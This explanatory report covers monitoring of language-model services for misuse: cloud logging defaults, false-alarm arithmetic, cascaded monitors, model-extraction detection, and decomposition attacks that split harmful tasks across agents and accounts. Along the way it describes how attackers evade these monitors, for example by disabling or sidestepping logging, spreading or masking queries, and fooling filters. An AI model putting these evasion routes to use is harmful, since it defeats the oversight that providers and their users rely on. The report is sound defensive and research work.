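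### What cloud services record by default

A company that rents a model through a cloud service writes less of the logging code itself. The provider's default settings determine what is logged until someone changes them, so at a company that never thought about logging, an investigator will find only what the defaults record. The defaults don't show how many customers change them.

| Service | Recorded from the start | Recorded only if the customer arranges it |
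|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock, `bedrock-runtime` | Configuration changes; most model calls, without their text | Prompts and answers; agent calls; document retrieval; filter decisions |
| Amazon Bedrock, `bedrock-mantle` | Configuration changes | Model calls, without their text |
| Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI | Configuration changes | Model calls; prompts and answers |
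| Microsoft's Azure OpenAI | Configuration changes; totals such as the number of requests | Individual requests; prompts and answers |

#### Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out models from several developers through its Bedrock service. Bedrock's log of prompts and answers, called invocation logging, is "disabled by default", according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. A customer who turns it on gets the full request and response, along with the caller's identity, the model and the time. The setting applies to one account in one region, so a company that turns it on only for its American servers has no such record of calls to its European ones. AWS keeps the logs until someone deletes the logging configuration. An intruder with the right permissions can check the setting to learn whether the customer is logging prompts.

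CloudTrail, Amazon's general record of account activity, records calls to the models even without invocation logging. It is on from the day the customer opens the account and, according to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*, includes the standard model calls by default. The example record in that document contains the caller, network address, client software, time and model, but no prompt or answer. CloudTrail also records changes to Bedrock's configuration, which would include an intruder turning off invocation logging. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history* gives the retention period as 90 days, and a customer who wants a longer record must set up a "trail" that copies events into storage.

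This default record would be quite good evidence of a stolen credential, but much less useful in the insurance case from the previous section. If the claims assistant called Bedrock under its own identity, CloudTrail would list the assistant instead of employee u-2207 and contain neither the employee's request nor the garage's estimate. Invocation logging would record both. It also has an optional field for labels from the calling application, where the developers could put the employee's account.

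An AWS invocation log entry holds inputs and outputs of up to 100 kilobytes each. AWS can save larger ones only in S3, its file storage service, so a company that sends its logs only to CloudWatch, Amazon's log search service, would lose the text of inputs above that limit.

Bedrock has a second endpoint (an address to which applications send requests) called `bedrock-mantle`, which logs less by default. According to AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail*, CloudTrail doesn't record model calls to this endpoint unless the customer turns on that logging and pays for it. Invocation logging doesn't cover the endpoint, so a company that wants the prompts has to log them in its own application. Moving an application to `bedrock-mantle` can therefore remove its model calls from the log even if nobody changes a logging setting. Detection rules written for the old endpoint will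 also miss the new traffic, because the two endpoints use different source names.

Extra records can also cause false alarms. When a model streams its answer piece by piece, AWS writes one CloudTrail event for the call and another when the answer is complete. If the trail includes Bedrock's optional events, it also receives a copy of each, for a total of four events per question. A rule that counts events per hour could flag an ordinary user, so AWS advises customers to count only the events marked as API calls.

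Logging agent activity raises the same problem of volume. AWS offers a gateway that connects agents to their tools, with request logging off by default. AWS warns that a busy gateway can quickly generate thousands of logs, and tells customers to be mindful of how long they leave logging on. That advice makes sense for controlling costs, but an attack could easily happen while logging is off, and the gateway would then have no record of the requests involved.

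#### Google

Google divides its records differently. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI audit logging information* describes Admin Activity logs, which record changes such as deploying or deleting a model and which customers cannot turn off. Google Cloud keeps these logs for a fixed 400 days. Requests to a model go into Data Access logs, which are off by default. An investigator at a company with default settings could therefore find out who deployed a model during the retention period, but not who sent requests to it.

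Once a customer turns on Data Access logs, Google saves the entries in a default store. According to the technical blogger kenzo0107 (2026), this store keeps them for only 30 days unless the customer changes the period. Customers can also copy the entries elsewhere to keep them longer.

The text of prompts and answers is in a third log, which is awkward to join to the others. According to Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs*, Data Access logs contain the caller's identity and network address but no prompts, while request-response logs contain the prompts but neither the identity nor the address. Customers choose what share of requests the request-response logs sample. To find out who sent a particular prompt, an investigator needs both logs and a way to match their entries.

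What the logs show also depends on how an application signs in. If it uses a standard Google Cloud API key, the Data Access log attributes every request to the one service account behind that key, whoever sent it. Requests made with keys for Google's simplified "express mode" produce no Data Access log visible to the customer. Logging can also have gaps for models from other developers. For Anthropic's models, Google Cloud supports request-response logging only on single-region endpoints.

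Finished products can also have text logging off by default. Google's Gemini Enterprise assistant logs prompts and responses only if an administrator turns this on, IT Brief New Zealand reported.

#### Microsoft

According to Microsoft's *Monitor Azure OpenAI*, Azure automatically stores metrics (running totals) and an activity log of changes to the customer's resources. It also generates logs of individual operations, but does not store them until the customer creates a "diagnostic setting" that specifies what to keep and where to send it. Storing these logs in Microsoft's own log service costs extra.

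These logs don't contain the inputs and outputs either, according to *Microsoft Foundry Integration*, documentation from Elastic, which sells log search software. (Foundry is the Microsoft platform that now includes Azure OpenAI.) Elastic's solution is to route requests through a separate Microsoft gateway that can log the text. Purview, Microsoft's compliance software, can also store Foundry prompts and responses in an audit log if an administrator turns on the connection. Microsoft introduced this connection as a preview in December 2025 and scheduled it for worldwide release from May 2026.

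The automatic metrics can still help customers notice changes such as a jump in use. Microsoft counts requests, the amount of text processed and the requests its content filter blocked. It also counts potentially abusive users. Customers can break that count down by model deployment but not by person, so a customer with default settings could learn that it has three such users but have no stored requests from which to identify them.

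## What arithmetic and theory say about finding attacks in logs

A company that turns on all of this logging still has to find the attacks in the logs. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector has a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, which both seem excellent.

### Why most alerts are false

The detector flags 99 of the 100 malicious requests. It also flags 0.1% of the 9,999,900 harmless ones, which is about 10,000. Its precision is therefore

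99 / (99 + 10,000) ≈ 1%

If an analyst needs five minutes per alert, checking one day's alerts takes about 840 hours, which would occupy more than 100 analysts for an eight-hour day.

The cause is the *base rate*, the share of all events that are malicious, here 1 in 100,000. A lower false positive rate would improve precision a great deal, but better recall would hardly help because the detector already misses only one malicious request. A false positive rate of 0.01% would give 1,000 false alerts a day and a precision of 9%, and at 0.001% about half the alerts would be real.

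Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this argument to computer intrusions. He imagined a site with a couple of dozen users, a million log records a day and two intrusions a day that each affect ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised false alarms on 1 in 100,000 harmless records, two thirds of its alarms would be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be. Readers can redo the sum with their own traffic figures. Axelsson doubted that detectors could reach such a low false alarm rate while still catching at least half of the intrusions. He expected the problem to get worse because faster computers would produce more records without a matching rise in intrusions.

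The 0.1% in the example is not especially pessimistic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that screens conversations with a language model for harmful content and refuses 0.05% of production traffic. At 10 million requests a day, that would be 5,000 refusals, and if only 100 requests were malicious, at least 4,900 of the refusals would be mistakes.

A test set with as many attacks as harmless requests can hide this problem. On 1,000 of each, the example's detector would flag 990 malicious requests and 1 harmless one, for a precision of 99.9%. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that more than half used unsuitable performance measures, at least in part. They recommend reporting precision and recall, but warn that precision also misleads when the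 test data contain too many attacks.

Another approach is to set a limit on false alarms, based on how many analysts can handle, and measure how many attacks a detector finds within it. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, did this with simulated logs of about 415,000 events a day, modelled on Google's published infrastructure. Rules that matched known bad patterns found 73% of the attacks, with 4,640 false alarms a day. When limited to 100 false alarms a day, they found 1%. The simulation also supported Axelsson's worry about growth. When Canale made the simulated company ten times larger but kept the limit at ten false alarms a day, the share of attacks found fell by half.

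### Counting flags per account

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that responding to every signal is expensive, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes a waiting-time policy for deciding when to respond. A simple way to wait is to count flags per account and alert an analyst only when an account reaches five in a day.

Suppose the 10 million requests come from 100,000 accounts that send 100 each. If *p* is the probability that the detector flags any one request, and its decisions are independent, the probability that an account collects at least five flags is

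1 − Σ C(100, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(100 − k), summed over k = 0 to 4

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k requests out of 100. For a harmless account *p* is 0.001, and the result is about 7 in 100 million. Over all 100,000 accounts, chance alone would produce one false alarm every five months or so.

Now suppose one attacker sends all 100 malicious requests from one account, and the detector is much worse than before, flagging each request with a probability of only 10%. The account will get ten flags on average, and the probability that it gets at least five is nearly 98%.

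| Flags needed for an alert | Harmless accounts reported per day | Chance of catching the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,500 | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 460 | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 15 | 99.8% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 99.2% |
| 5 | 0.007 | 97.6% |

A detector that misses nine out of ten malicious requests can still find the attacker almost every time, with hardly any false alarms. This result depends on two assumptions that often fail.

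One assumption is that a harmless user's flags are independent, but a detector tends to make the same mistake about the same person. A toxicologist who asks about poisons all day will keep setting it off. Suppose it wrongly flags half the requests from 200 such accounts and none from anybody else. That makes 10,000 false flags, so the false positive rate is still 0.1%, but nearly all 200 accounts now pass the threshold every day. With one attacker among them, precision is about 0.5%, which is worse than when the service counted single requests. Analysts could check the 200 accounts once and exempt them, but then they would miss a thief who stole one of those users' API keys.

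A less drastic remedy is to give less weight to rules that fire often. Canale gives each signal a weight

w = s / (1 + f/10)

where *s* is the signal's score, between 0 and 1, and *f* is the number of times a day its rule fires. A score of 0.9 becomes a weight of 0.82 if the rule fires once a day, but only 0.09 if it fires 90 times. Each signal then raises the account's risk from *r* to 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w). Two signals with weights of 0.5 take an account from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75, past the alert level of 0.7. Within ten false alarms a day, this method found 49% of the simulated attacks, against 10% for a version that discounted frequent rules only mildly. The price is that an attack which sets off only a noisy rule will count for little.

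The other assumption is that the attacker uses one account. If the attacker spreads the 100 requests over 100 accounts, the detector still flags about ten requests, but no account gets more than one flag from the attack. Lowering the threshold to one flag would catch about ten of the attacker's accounts along with 9,500 harmless ones. A provider that can link the accounts, for example by payment or network data, can add up their flags as if they came from one account. In Canale's simulation, passing part of each signal's weight to linked people, devices and services raised recall on attacks that crossed several systems from 62% to 81%, under the same limit of ten false alarms a day. But the simulation supplied every table needed to make those links. On a real log from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which had a single source and no such tables, Canale's methods found the red team's activity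 within the limit only once.

An attacker can also go slowly. Suppose one account mixes the 100 malicious requests into a month of normal use, 3,000 requests in all. The service could count flags by the month, but a harmless account would then average three flags, and about 18,500 accounts would reach five by chance. To keep false alarms rare, the service would have to raise the threshold to about 15 flags, which would catch the attacker only about 31% of the time.

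### The cost of storing and reading the records

If each request and its answer take 8 kilobytes, the log grows by 80 gigabytes a day, or 29 terabytes a year. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, keeping a year's text would cost about $600 a month. Copies and search indexes would add to that, but storage is a small expense for a service of this size.

Having a language model read the logs costs far more. Providers charge by the token, a short piece of a word. At 2,000 tokens per request, the model would read 20 billion tokens a day. *Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026) lists prices for small "decision models" that answer a yes-or-no question with a probability. TypeSafe's Jev costs $0.042 per million tokens and Cloudflare's Clef costs $0.24, so reading everything would cost $840 or $4,800 a day. A stronger model at an assumed $3 per million tokens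 would cost $60,000 a day, or about $22 million a year.

Agents are harder to monitor because whether one step is suspicious may depend on the steps before it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) gives a formula in which the number of tokens a monitor reads grows with the square of the number of messages if it rereads the whole history at every step. For a task with 20 messages of 2,000 tokens each, the monitor reads 420,000 tokens this way, compared with 40,000 if it reads each message once.

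Simpler detectors cost almost nothing to run. Canale's cost less than $0.0003 per million events, and the constraint was the number of alerts analysts could read. Counting an account's requests or checking where it signed in doesn't require a language model.

### What sampling and staged filters save, and what they lose

A service can spend less on reading logs by reading only a sample, or by using a cheap model to choose what a stronger, more expensive model reads. The table uses Jev's price for the cheap model and $3 per million tokens for the stronger one.

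| Method | Read by the stronger model per day | Daily cost | Attacks it tends to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 20 billion tokens | $60,000 | Those the model fails to recognise |
| Random 1% of requests | 200 million tokens | $600 | Attacks that need only a few requests |
| All requests from 1% of accounts | 200 million tokens | $600 | Short attacks from accounts outside the day's sample |
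| Cheap filter on everything, stronger model on the top 1% | 200 million tokens | $1,440 | Attacks unfamiliar to the filter; extraction |

A random 1% sample of requests would contain, on average, one of the 100 malicious ones, with a 37% chance of containing none. The five-flag rule would also be useless on such a sample, because most accounts would have at most one request in it. Sampling whole accounts keeps each account's pattern intact. A service that checked 1% of its accounts each day in rotation would read each account one day in every 100. This should eventually expose someone who attacks every day, but would probably miss a thief who uses a stolen key for a weekend.

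With a staged filter, or *cascade*, the cheap model looks at every request and passes the suspicious ones on. *StepShield* (2026) gives the cost per step as

C = c_s + α · c_l

where *c_s* is the price of the cheap check, *c_l* is the price of the expensive one and *α* is the share of steps passed on. Nearly all traffic is harmless, so *α* depends almost entirely on how much harmless traffic looks suspicious. When *StepShield* raised the share of misbehaving agents from 1% to 20%, *α* rose only from 25.1% to 26.9%, and the cascade still saved about three quarters of the cost.

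A cascade can also improve precision. *Agentic Security* (2026) points out that if the two stages make independent errors, their recalls multiply and so do their false positive rates. Suppose there are 100 malicious requests and 10 million harmless ones. The cheap filter passes on 95% of the malicious requests and 1% of the harmless ones, and the stronger model then flags 90% of the malicious requests it receives and 0.1% of the harmless ones. Together they flag about 86 malicious and 100 harmless requests, a precision of 46%. But the two models may well misclassify the same harmless requests, particularly if they come from the same family. If the stronger model flagged 5% of the harmless requests the filter passed on, it would raise 5,000 false alerts and precision would fall below 2%. *Agentic Security* therefore recommends a second stage that differs from the first in some important way,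 such as a model from another provider or a rule-based check of something that the first-stage model cannot fake.

Providers that run their own models can do the filtering with less computation. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a system in which a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. The probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity as it answers. This system adds about 1% to the computation. A company that rents a model usually has no access to that internal activity, so it has to pay for the text to be read again.

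Nobody examines what the filter closes. To test how much that matters, Kisielewicz and colleagues inserted attacks on websites into recorded browsing traffic. They trained a small language model, ModernBERT, on all but one family of attacks, then tested it on the missing family, allowing it to forward 5% of harmless requests. When the missing family was path traversal, which tries to reach files outside a website's public folder, ModernBERT forwarded only 50% to 81% of the attacks over ten training runs. It forwarded nearly all of the same attacks when its training had included that family. Jev and Clef, with no training on the test's data, forwarded at least 97.6% of the attacks in every family, though their makers may have trained them on these well-known public attacks.

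Jev also forwarded 37% of exploit requests to the second stage after the researchers had removed the attack itself, so its decisions depended partly on how the requests looked. An attacker can exploit this kind of weakness to hide attacks or to flood the second stage with harmless requests. A search guided by Jev's own scores got 43% of the attacks past it within 300 queries, although Jev caught many of those when queried again. Adding meaningless parameters to harmless requests made Clef forward 97% of them, enough to overwhelm the second stage. These were web requests rather than prompts, so the percentages may not apply to language models.

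The second stage also discards some attacks. When Canale had a language model review alerts before analysts saw them, it removed 90% of the false alarms but also 31% to 44% of the attacks. It removed even more attacks when attackers wrote an innocent explanation into a field they controlled. Canale's best design sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts without model review.

Extraction is hard to detect with a filter that checks one request at a time, because each query can look ordinary. The service has to compare many queries to detect it, and an attacker can choose queries with that comparison in mind.

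### Can a monitor recognise extraction from queries alone?

Cryptography sets a mathematical limit on finding attacks in logs. In *Covert Learning*, Canetti and Karchmer (2021) asked whether someone could learn an unknown function by choosing inputs and seeing the outputs, while an observer who sees them too learns nothing. For a model provider, the function is the model, the learner is the extractor and the observer is the provider's monitor.

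Their definition of "nothing" requires that a program given only random inputs and the model's answers to them can produce a fake log that no efficient monitor can distinguish from the extractor's real one. An efficient monitor is one whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Such a monitor therefore cannot tell the extractor from a customer who sends random inputs.

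The method is easiest to see for a *parity function*, which looks at certain secret positions in a string of bits and reports whether the number of ones there is odd. If addition works without carrying, so that 1 + 1 = 0, the function's answer to a sum of inputs is the sum of its answers to each. The extractor proceeds as follows:

1. It sends a batch of random inputs and keeps the answers.
2. It secretly selects some of those inputs, adds them together and flips a few bits at random. The result is a mask.
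3. It adds the mask to the query it really wants to ask, and sends the sum, which looks like one more random input.
4. It subtracts the answers it already has for the selected inputs. What remains is the answer it wanted, apart from occasional errors caused by the flipped bits.

To see through the mask, the monitor would have to work out which inputs the extractor selected. The flipped bits turn this from routine algebra into a problem called Learning Parity with Noise, which nobody knows how to solve efficiently. Canetti and Karchmer assume, as cryptographers commonly do, that no efficient solution exists.

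The method also extends to decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. The extractor can no longer decode each answer, but it can combine many of them to find small groups of input bits related to the output. From these it builds a model about as accurate as the best decision tree of moderate size. The proof needs the stronger assumption that even algorithms much slower than "efficient" ones cannot solve the noisy parity problem.

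In 2023 Karchmer applied this work to *observational defences*, which try to prevent model theft by watching queries. *Covert Quantum Learning* (Anand, Caro and colleagues, 2025), which Karchmer co-wrote, explains that covert learning algorithms can fool efficient detectors of model theft. It also explains that the result needs a hard problem because, if random inputs were enough to learn the model, the extractor could send them and would need no disguise. A monitor that accepts customers with random inputs therefore fails whether or not such inputs are enough to learn the model.

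But few real services have such customers. The disguise is a uniformly random string of bits, and an insurance company whose assistant received thousands of them would have good reason to block the sender. The proofs cover parity functions and decision trees, and do not show how to copy a large language model with questions that look like ordinary conversation. The provider can also still count, limit and charge for queries. And the proofs concern a monitor with access only to queries and answers, while a provider also has sign-in and payment records. Still, the theorem rules out a general guarantee that an efficient monitor will detect every extractor, whatever the model and its customers' normal queries.

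A simpler, non-cryptographic limit may matter more in practice. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, considers an attacker with many accounts that the provider cannot link. Suppose that in a share *π* of normal weeks, a harmless group of accounts sends exactly the kind of queries the attacker would send. If the monitor may raise a false alarm in at most a share *α* of normal weeks, it can detect the attack with a probability of at most *α/π*, because it must react to the harmless group as often as to the attacker. If such a group appears in one normal week out of five and the provider tolerates false alarms in 1% of normal weeks, the monitor can catch at most 5% of attacks. Such groups are common, for example a class with the same homework or a company whose scripts all use one template.

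If the attacker's queries differ even slightly from everyone else's, the evidence adds up over time. Khilar gives the average time to detection for the best possible test as about ln(1/α)/D weeks, where *D* measures the difference between a week with the attack and a week without it. With *α* at 1% and *D* at 0.5, that is about nine weeks. An attacker who halves *D* doubles the time to detection.

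An attacker who blends in also gets fewer useful answers. In WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, about 1.5% of the queries were on the mathematical topics that Khilar's hypothetical attacker wanted. An attacker who sent about 19,700 queries over twelve weeks with the same mix would have about 290 useful ones. Khilar calculates that the attacker could add only about 51 more useful queries before an ideal monitor, already set to watch the right accounts, would probably detect the attack.

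Khilar also built monitors and tested them on 17 weeks of WildChat not used to design them. When 50 attacking accounts sent questions from a mathematics dataset, the monitors detected the attack in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. When the attacker made half the queries ordinary chat, one monitor still had a detection rate of 50% to 96%. Khilar then trained a small model on the data each attack would have collected. Attacks that no monitor detected improved the model at most 42% as much as an easily detected attack did, though this result comes from one model and one mathematics test.

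Those 50 accounts made up at least 14% of the accounts under observation. When attackers controlled 2.5% or less, Khilar found no monitor that both detected them reliably and kept false alarms low. The attacker in the opening example controls 100 of 100,000 accounts, or 0.1%. The monitors also reacted to any group that concentrated on one topic, so a customer who used ten accounts to test the model on a standard set of mathematics problems looked like a thief. A reseller who secretly forwards real people's questions to the model may be even harder to find, because the questions are ordinary and the theoretical limit could apply in full.

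## Experiments on detecting attacks from model queries

Researchers have tested query monitors since at least 2018, first on image classifiers and more recently on language models. Most of these monitors are *stateful*, meaning they store earlier queries and compare each new one with them.

### Early detectors for image models

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, tried to detect model extraction from the distances between a client's queries. They expected a normal client's images to vary naturally, so that the distances would roughly follow a bell curve. The extraction attacks of the time generated many queries by changing earlier images in a controlled way, which produced spikes at particular distances. PRADA works in four steps:

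1. When a client submits an image, the model classifies it. PRADA measures how far the image is from the nearest stored image that the same client sent and the model put in the same class.
2. It adds this distance to the client's list, and stores the image too if it is far enough from the others.
3. Once the list has more than 100 distances, PRADA removes the outliers and calculates the Shapiro-Wilk statistic *W*, which lies between 0 and 1 and is low when the distances don't follow a bell curve.
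4. If *W* is below a threshold, PRADA reports an attack.

In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) tried to detect attackers searching for an adversarial input by submitting thousands of slightly different images. Their detector keeps a separate history of each account's queries. A neural network reduces each image to 256 numbers, so that similar-looking images get similar numbers. The detector calculates the average distance from a new query to its 50 nearest neighbours in the account's history, and flags the query if the average is too small.

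In a small invented example, the network reduces each image to one number, the detector uses three neighbours instead of 50, and the threshold is 0.5. The account has already sent three versions of a stop sign (2.0, 2.1 and 2.3), a bus (7.5) and a tree (9.0).

| New query | Number | Three smallest distances | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another version of the stop sign | 2.2 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.13 | Flagged |
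| A bicycle | 5.0 | 2.5, 2.7, 2.9 | 2.70 | Accepted |
| A second photo of the bus | 7.6 | 0.1, 1.4, 5.3 | 2.27 | Accepted |

The second bus photo has a very close neighbour, but only one, so the average stays high. This lets customers send the occasional near-duplicate.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares each query with earlier queries from all accounts, so an attacker cannot avoid detection by opening a new account. It rounds the pixel values, which removes tiny changes, and hashes every run of 20 or 50 neighbouring values together with a secret number. It keeps 50 of these hashes as the image's fingerprint and flags a query that shares more than 25 of them with any earlier query. Changing one value in a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels affects at most 20 of its 3,053 runs of 20 values, so nearly identical images have nearly identical fingerprints.

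| | PRADA | Nearest-neighbour detector | Blacklight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | *W* below 0.96 for digits or 0.87 for road signs | Set so that 0.1% of the training images would be flagged | More than 25 of 50 hashes shared |
| Test images | Handwritten digits; road signs | CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes | Digits, road signs, CIFAR-10 and the larger photographs in ImageNet |
| Attacks tested | Four kinds of extraction | Two kinds of search for adversarial inputs | Five kinds of search for adversarial inputs |
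| Detection | All three attacks on digits, after 120 to 5,560 queries; three of four on road signs, after 430 to 5,020 | Every attack, about once every 51 queries | Every attack, after 2 to 48 queries on average |
| False positives | None at these thresholds | 0.1% of queries, by design | Under 0.1% of queries |
| Memory | 1 to 2 MB for digits, or about 30 MB for road signs, per client with 6,000 queries | Up to 5.5 GB per account | Under 2 GB per million queries |

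PRADA uses 30 MB of memory per client, which would come to 3 terabytes for 100,000 clients. The 5.5 GB figure is for an extreme case, an account that sends 1,800 images a minute for 100 hours.

One of the attacks that Chen and colleagues tested needed about 325,200 queries and set off 6,377 alarms, or one every 51 queries. That is the fastest rate possible, because the detector needs 50 stored queries and clears its history after each alarm. If the operator closes the account after each alarm, the attacker needs thousands of accounts. But Li and colleagues found that when an attacker had plenty of accounts, the nearest-neighbour detector flagged fewer than 2% of the queries, and 78% to 100% of attacks succeeded when only those queries were rejected. When Blacklight rejected the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Attackers who adapted to detectors of this kind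 greatly reduced detection. In one of Chen and colleagues' own tests, the number of alarms fell from 6,377 to 97.

The harmless traffic in all three studies consisted mainly of images from research datasets. Real customers send related images, which can cause false alarms that a test set of distinct photographs would hardly reveal. When Juuti and colleagues simulated a car that photographs the same road sign 30 times as it approaches, the stricter threshold needed to catch their fourth attack caused many false alarms. Blacklight would also flag an application that resends a picture after a network failure, because the two fingerprints would be identical.

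Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues later derived upper limits on the detection rates of such similarity detectors and linked those limits to false positives in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023). PRADA's more basic problem was that its statistic depended on how attackers generated their images. According to *D-ADD* (2025), PRADA works on attacks that create synthetic variants but is unsuitable for later attacks such as KnockoffNets, which queries the model with images from another dataset.

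### Detecting distillation of language models

PRADA also fails on text. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) found that it did no better than chance, raising alarms on 49.0% of attackers' query streams and 51.6% of harmless users' streams.

Their own detector examines 1,500 queries at a time, from one account or many. It converts each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares the whole window with batches of past queries that the provider believes to be harmless. The comparison uses a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), whose square is

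average similarity within the window + average similarity within the harmless batch − 2 × average similarity between them

If all three averages are 0.6, the score is zero and the window looks normal. If the queries in the window have an average similarity of 0.8 to each other but only 0.5 to the harmless batch, whose own average is still 0.6, the score is 0.8 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.4. The detector compares harmless batches with each other and sets the threshold at the score that only 5% of those comparisons exceed.

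Liu and colleagues tested 14 combinations of attack and harmless queries. The detector wrongly flagged 0.3% of harmless windows of queries. It detected every window in which at least 25% of the queries came from an attacker, 93.7% of windows when that share was 10%, and 59.0% when it was 5%. Detection required large windows. In a test on five of the combinations, with attackers sending 5% of the queries, the detection rate was 1.2% for windows of 100 queries and 74.4% for windows of 1,500.

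Most of the harmless queries in these tests were film reviews, news items or other entries from public research datasets. Only the tests of medical extraction used questions from real chatbot users. The researchers split each set of harmless queries into one part for calibration and another for measuring false alarms, so both parts came from the same source. A real service doesn't have that advantage, because its users' interests change.

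Khilar included the MMD test in the WildChat experiments on extraction spread over many accounts. The test had a target false alarm rate of 1% but an actual rate of 11.6%. It detected a campaign of mathematics questions in 60% of weeks and one of programming questions in 32%. The two studies used different windows and text encoders, so the traffic may not explain the whole difference in results. But changing traffic was clearly a problem, since thresholds that Khilar set once on early weeks raised false alarms in 12% of later weeks instead of the intended 1%.

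A service with 10 million requests a day would fill about 6,700 windows of 1,500 queries. A false positive rate of 0.3% would mean about 20 false alarms a day, and 11.6% would mean more than 770. Each alarm would cover all 1,500 queries in a window without identifying the ones that caused it.

These detectors need a clean record of normal traffic, which is hard to guarantee if an attack has already begun. When Liu and colleagues made 5% of the supposedly harmless reference queries malicious, false positives rose from 1.1% to 62.7%. In Khilar's experiments, attack traffic in the weeks used for calibration cut the most robust monitor's detection rate from 98% to 32%. A provider can keep an older reference set, but it will gradually stop resembling current customers' queries.

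When one of Khilar's monitors detected an attack, 94% to 100% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the attacker, but it flagged only 12% to 31% of the attacker's accounts. Banning the flagged accounts would still leave most of the attacker's accounts active.

### Finding related accounts from timing

Accounts in a campaign may have more in common than query text. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) used only the time each request arrived and the time its answer finished.

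Suppose a program has eight workers that share 40 accounts. Each worker sends a request, waits for the answer and then sends another request, often through a different account. At most eight accounts are busy at once, and the number hardly changes, because a worker that finishes on one account soon starts on another. If 40 unrelated people used those accounts, the number would vary much more. Khilar measures this with

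R = variance of the total number of requests in progress / sum of the variances for each account

If two accounts are each busy half the time, each has a variance of 0.25, so the denominator is 0.5. If the accounts are independent, the variance of the total is also 0.5 and *R* is 1. If exactly one account is busy at any time, the total never changes and *R* is 0. In a live test, six workers sharing 40 accounts gave an *R* of about 0.1, while random groups of simulated users had values close to 1. Other statistics test for particular patterns, such as accounts taking turns in a fixed order.

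Khilar then tested the method on three separate hours of logs from Chutes, a public service that runs language models. Each hour had 1,611 to 3,069 active accounts, and Khilar added 11 simulated groups. The detector flagged at most 4% of random groups of real accounts. For four of the simulated groups, Khilar gave the method a fifth of each group's accounts and had it rank all other accounts by how closely their timing matched. After 20 minutes of traffic, an account from the group had a 94% to 100% chance of ranking above a randomly chosen outside account.

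Even at 94%, about 180 of 3,000 outside accounts would rank above the average account from the group, which leaves the analyst many accounts to check. One of the four groups represented a legitimate company that spread its work over several accounts, and it looked just like an attacker. Timing can therefore help an analyst decide which accounts to investigate next, but it isn't enough to justify banning them.

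The method also needs a known member of the group to start from. When Khilar searched all the accounts for a simulated group without naming any of its members, the search failed in all three hours. Attackers who knew the detectors could avoid them, although in some cases this slowed them by 39% to 45%. Avoiding the detectors barely slowed them where each account had a generous request limit.

### Harmful tasks split into harmless-looking requests

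In a *decomposition attack*, an attacker splits a forbidden task into parts that a model will help with, requests each part separately and combines the answers. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes an attacker with two models, a weak one without safeguards and a strong one with them. The weak model splits the task and combines the answers, and the strong model does the difficult parts. A fair test needs tasks that the weak model cannot complete alone, because otherwise the attacker gains nothing from the strong one.

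*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) applies this rule to a benchmark built from 101 handwritten tasks in eight categories. Each task is a graph showing which steps need the results of others, and every step must look harmless on its own. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* covers openly harmful requests as well as split tasks, and has a harder version in which every second request is harmless and unrelated. It gives a monitor credit for flagging any part of a split task, even a part that the agent then refuses. This scoring is generous, since the flagged request could be one that would have failed anyway.

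Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built an attack and a monitor for it in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. In the attack, a weaker model gave small pieces of difficult security exercises to stronger agents that did not know the overall goal. The weaker model solved 37% to 40% of the exercises this way, but none directly. A standard monitor that read one conversation at a time caught this attack only about a fifth as often as earlier attacks.

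The new monitor combines evidence from different accounts:

1. A language model gives each request a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. The system converts the conversation into numbers and adds it to a cluster of similar conversations, whoever sent them.
3. If the request looks suspicious enough, or its cluster has collected enough suspicious conversations, the system selects the most suspicious ones.
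4. A language model reads these together and decides whether to allow the request.

The monitor relies on similarities between the pieces of one attack, so it doesn't need information about which accounts belong to the same person. About 99% of requests skip the last step, so most users experience a delay close to that of a standard monitor.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
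|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Combining evidence clearly helped, and the monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. An attack counts as caught if the monitor refuses any of its harmful requests, so the attacker may already have completed some steps. False alarms are a bigger problem. With 272 harmful conversations among 27,200 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 1.47% means about 400 wrongful refusals, which is more than the number of harmful conversations.

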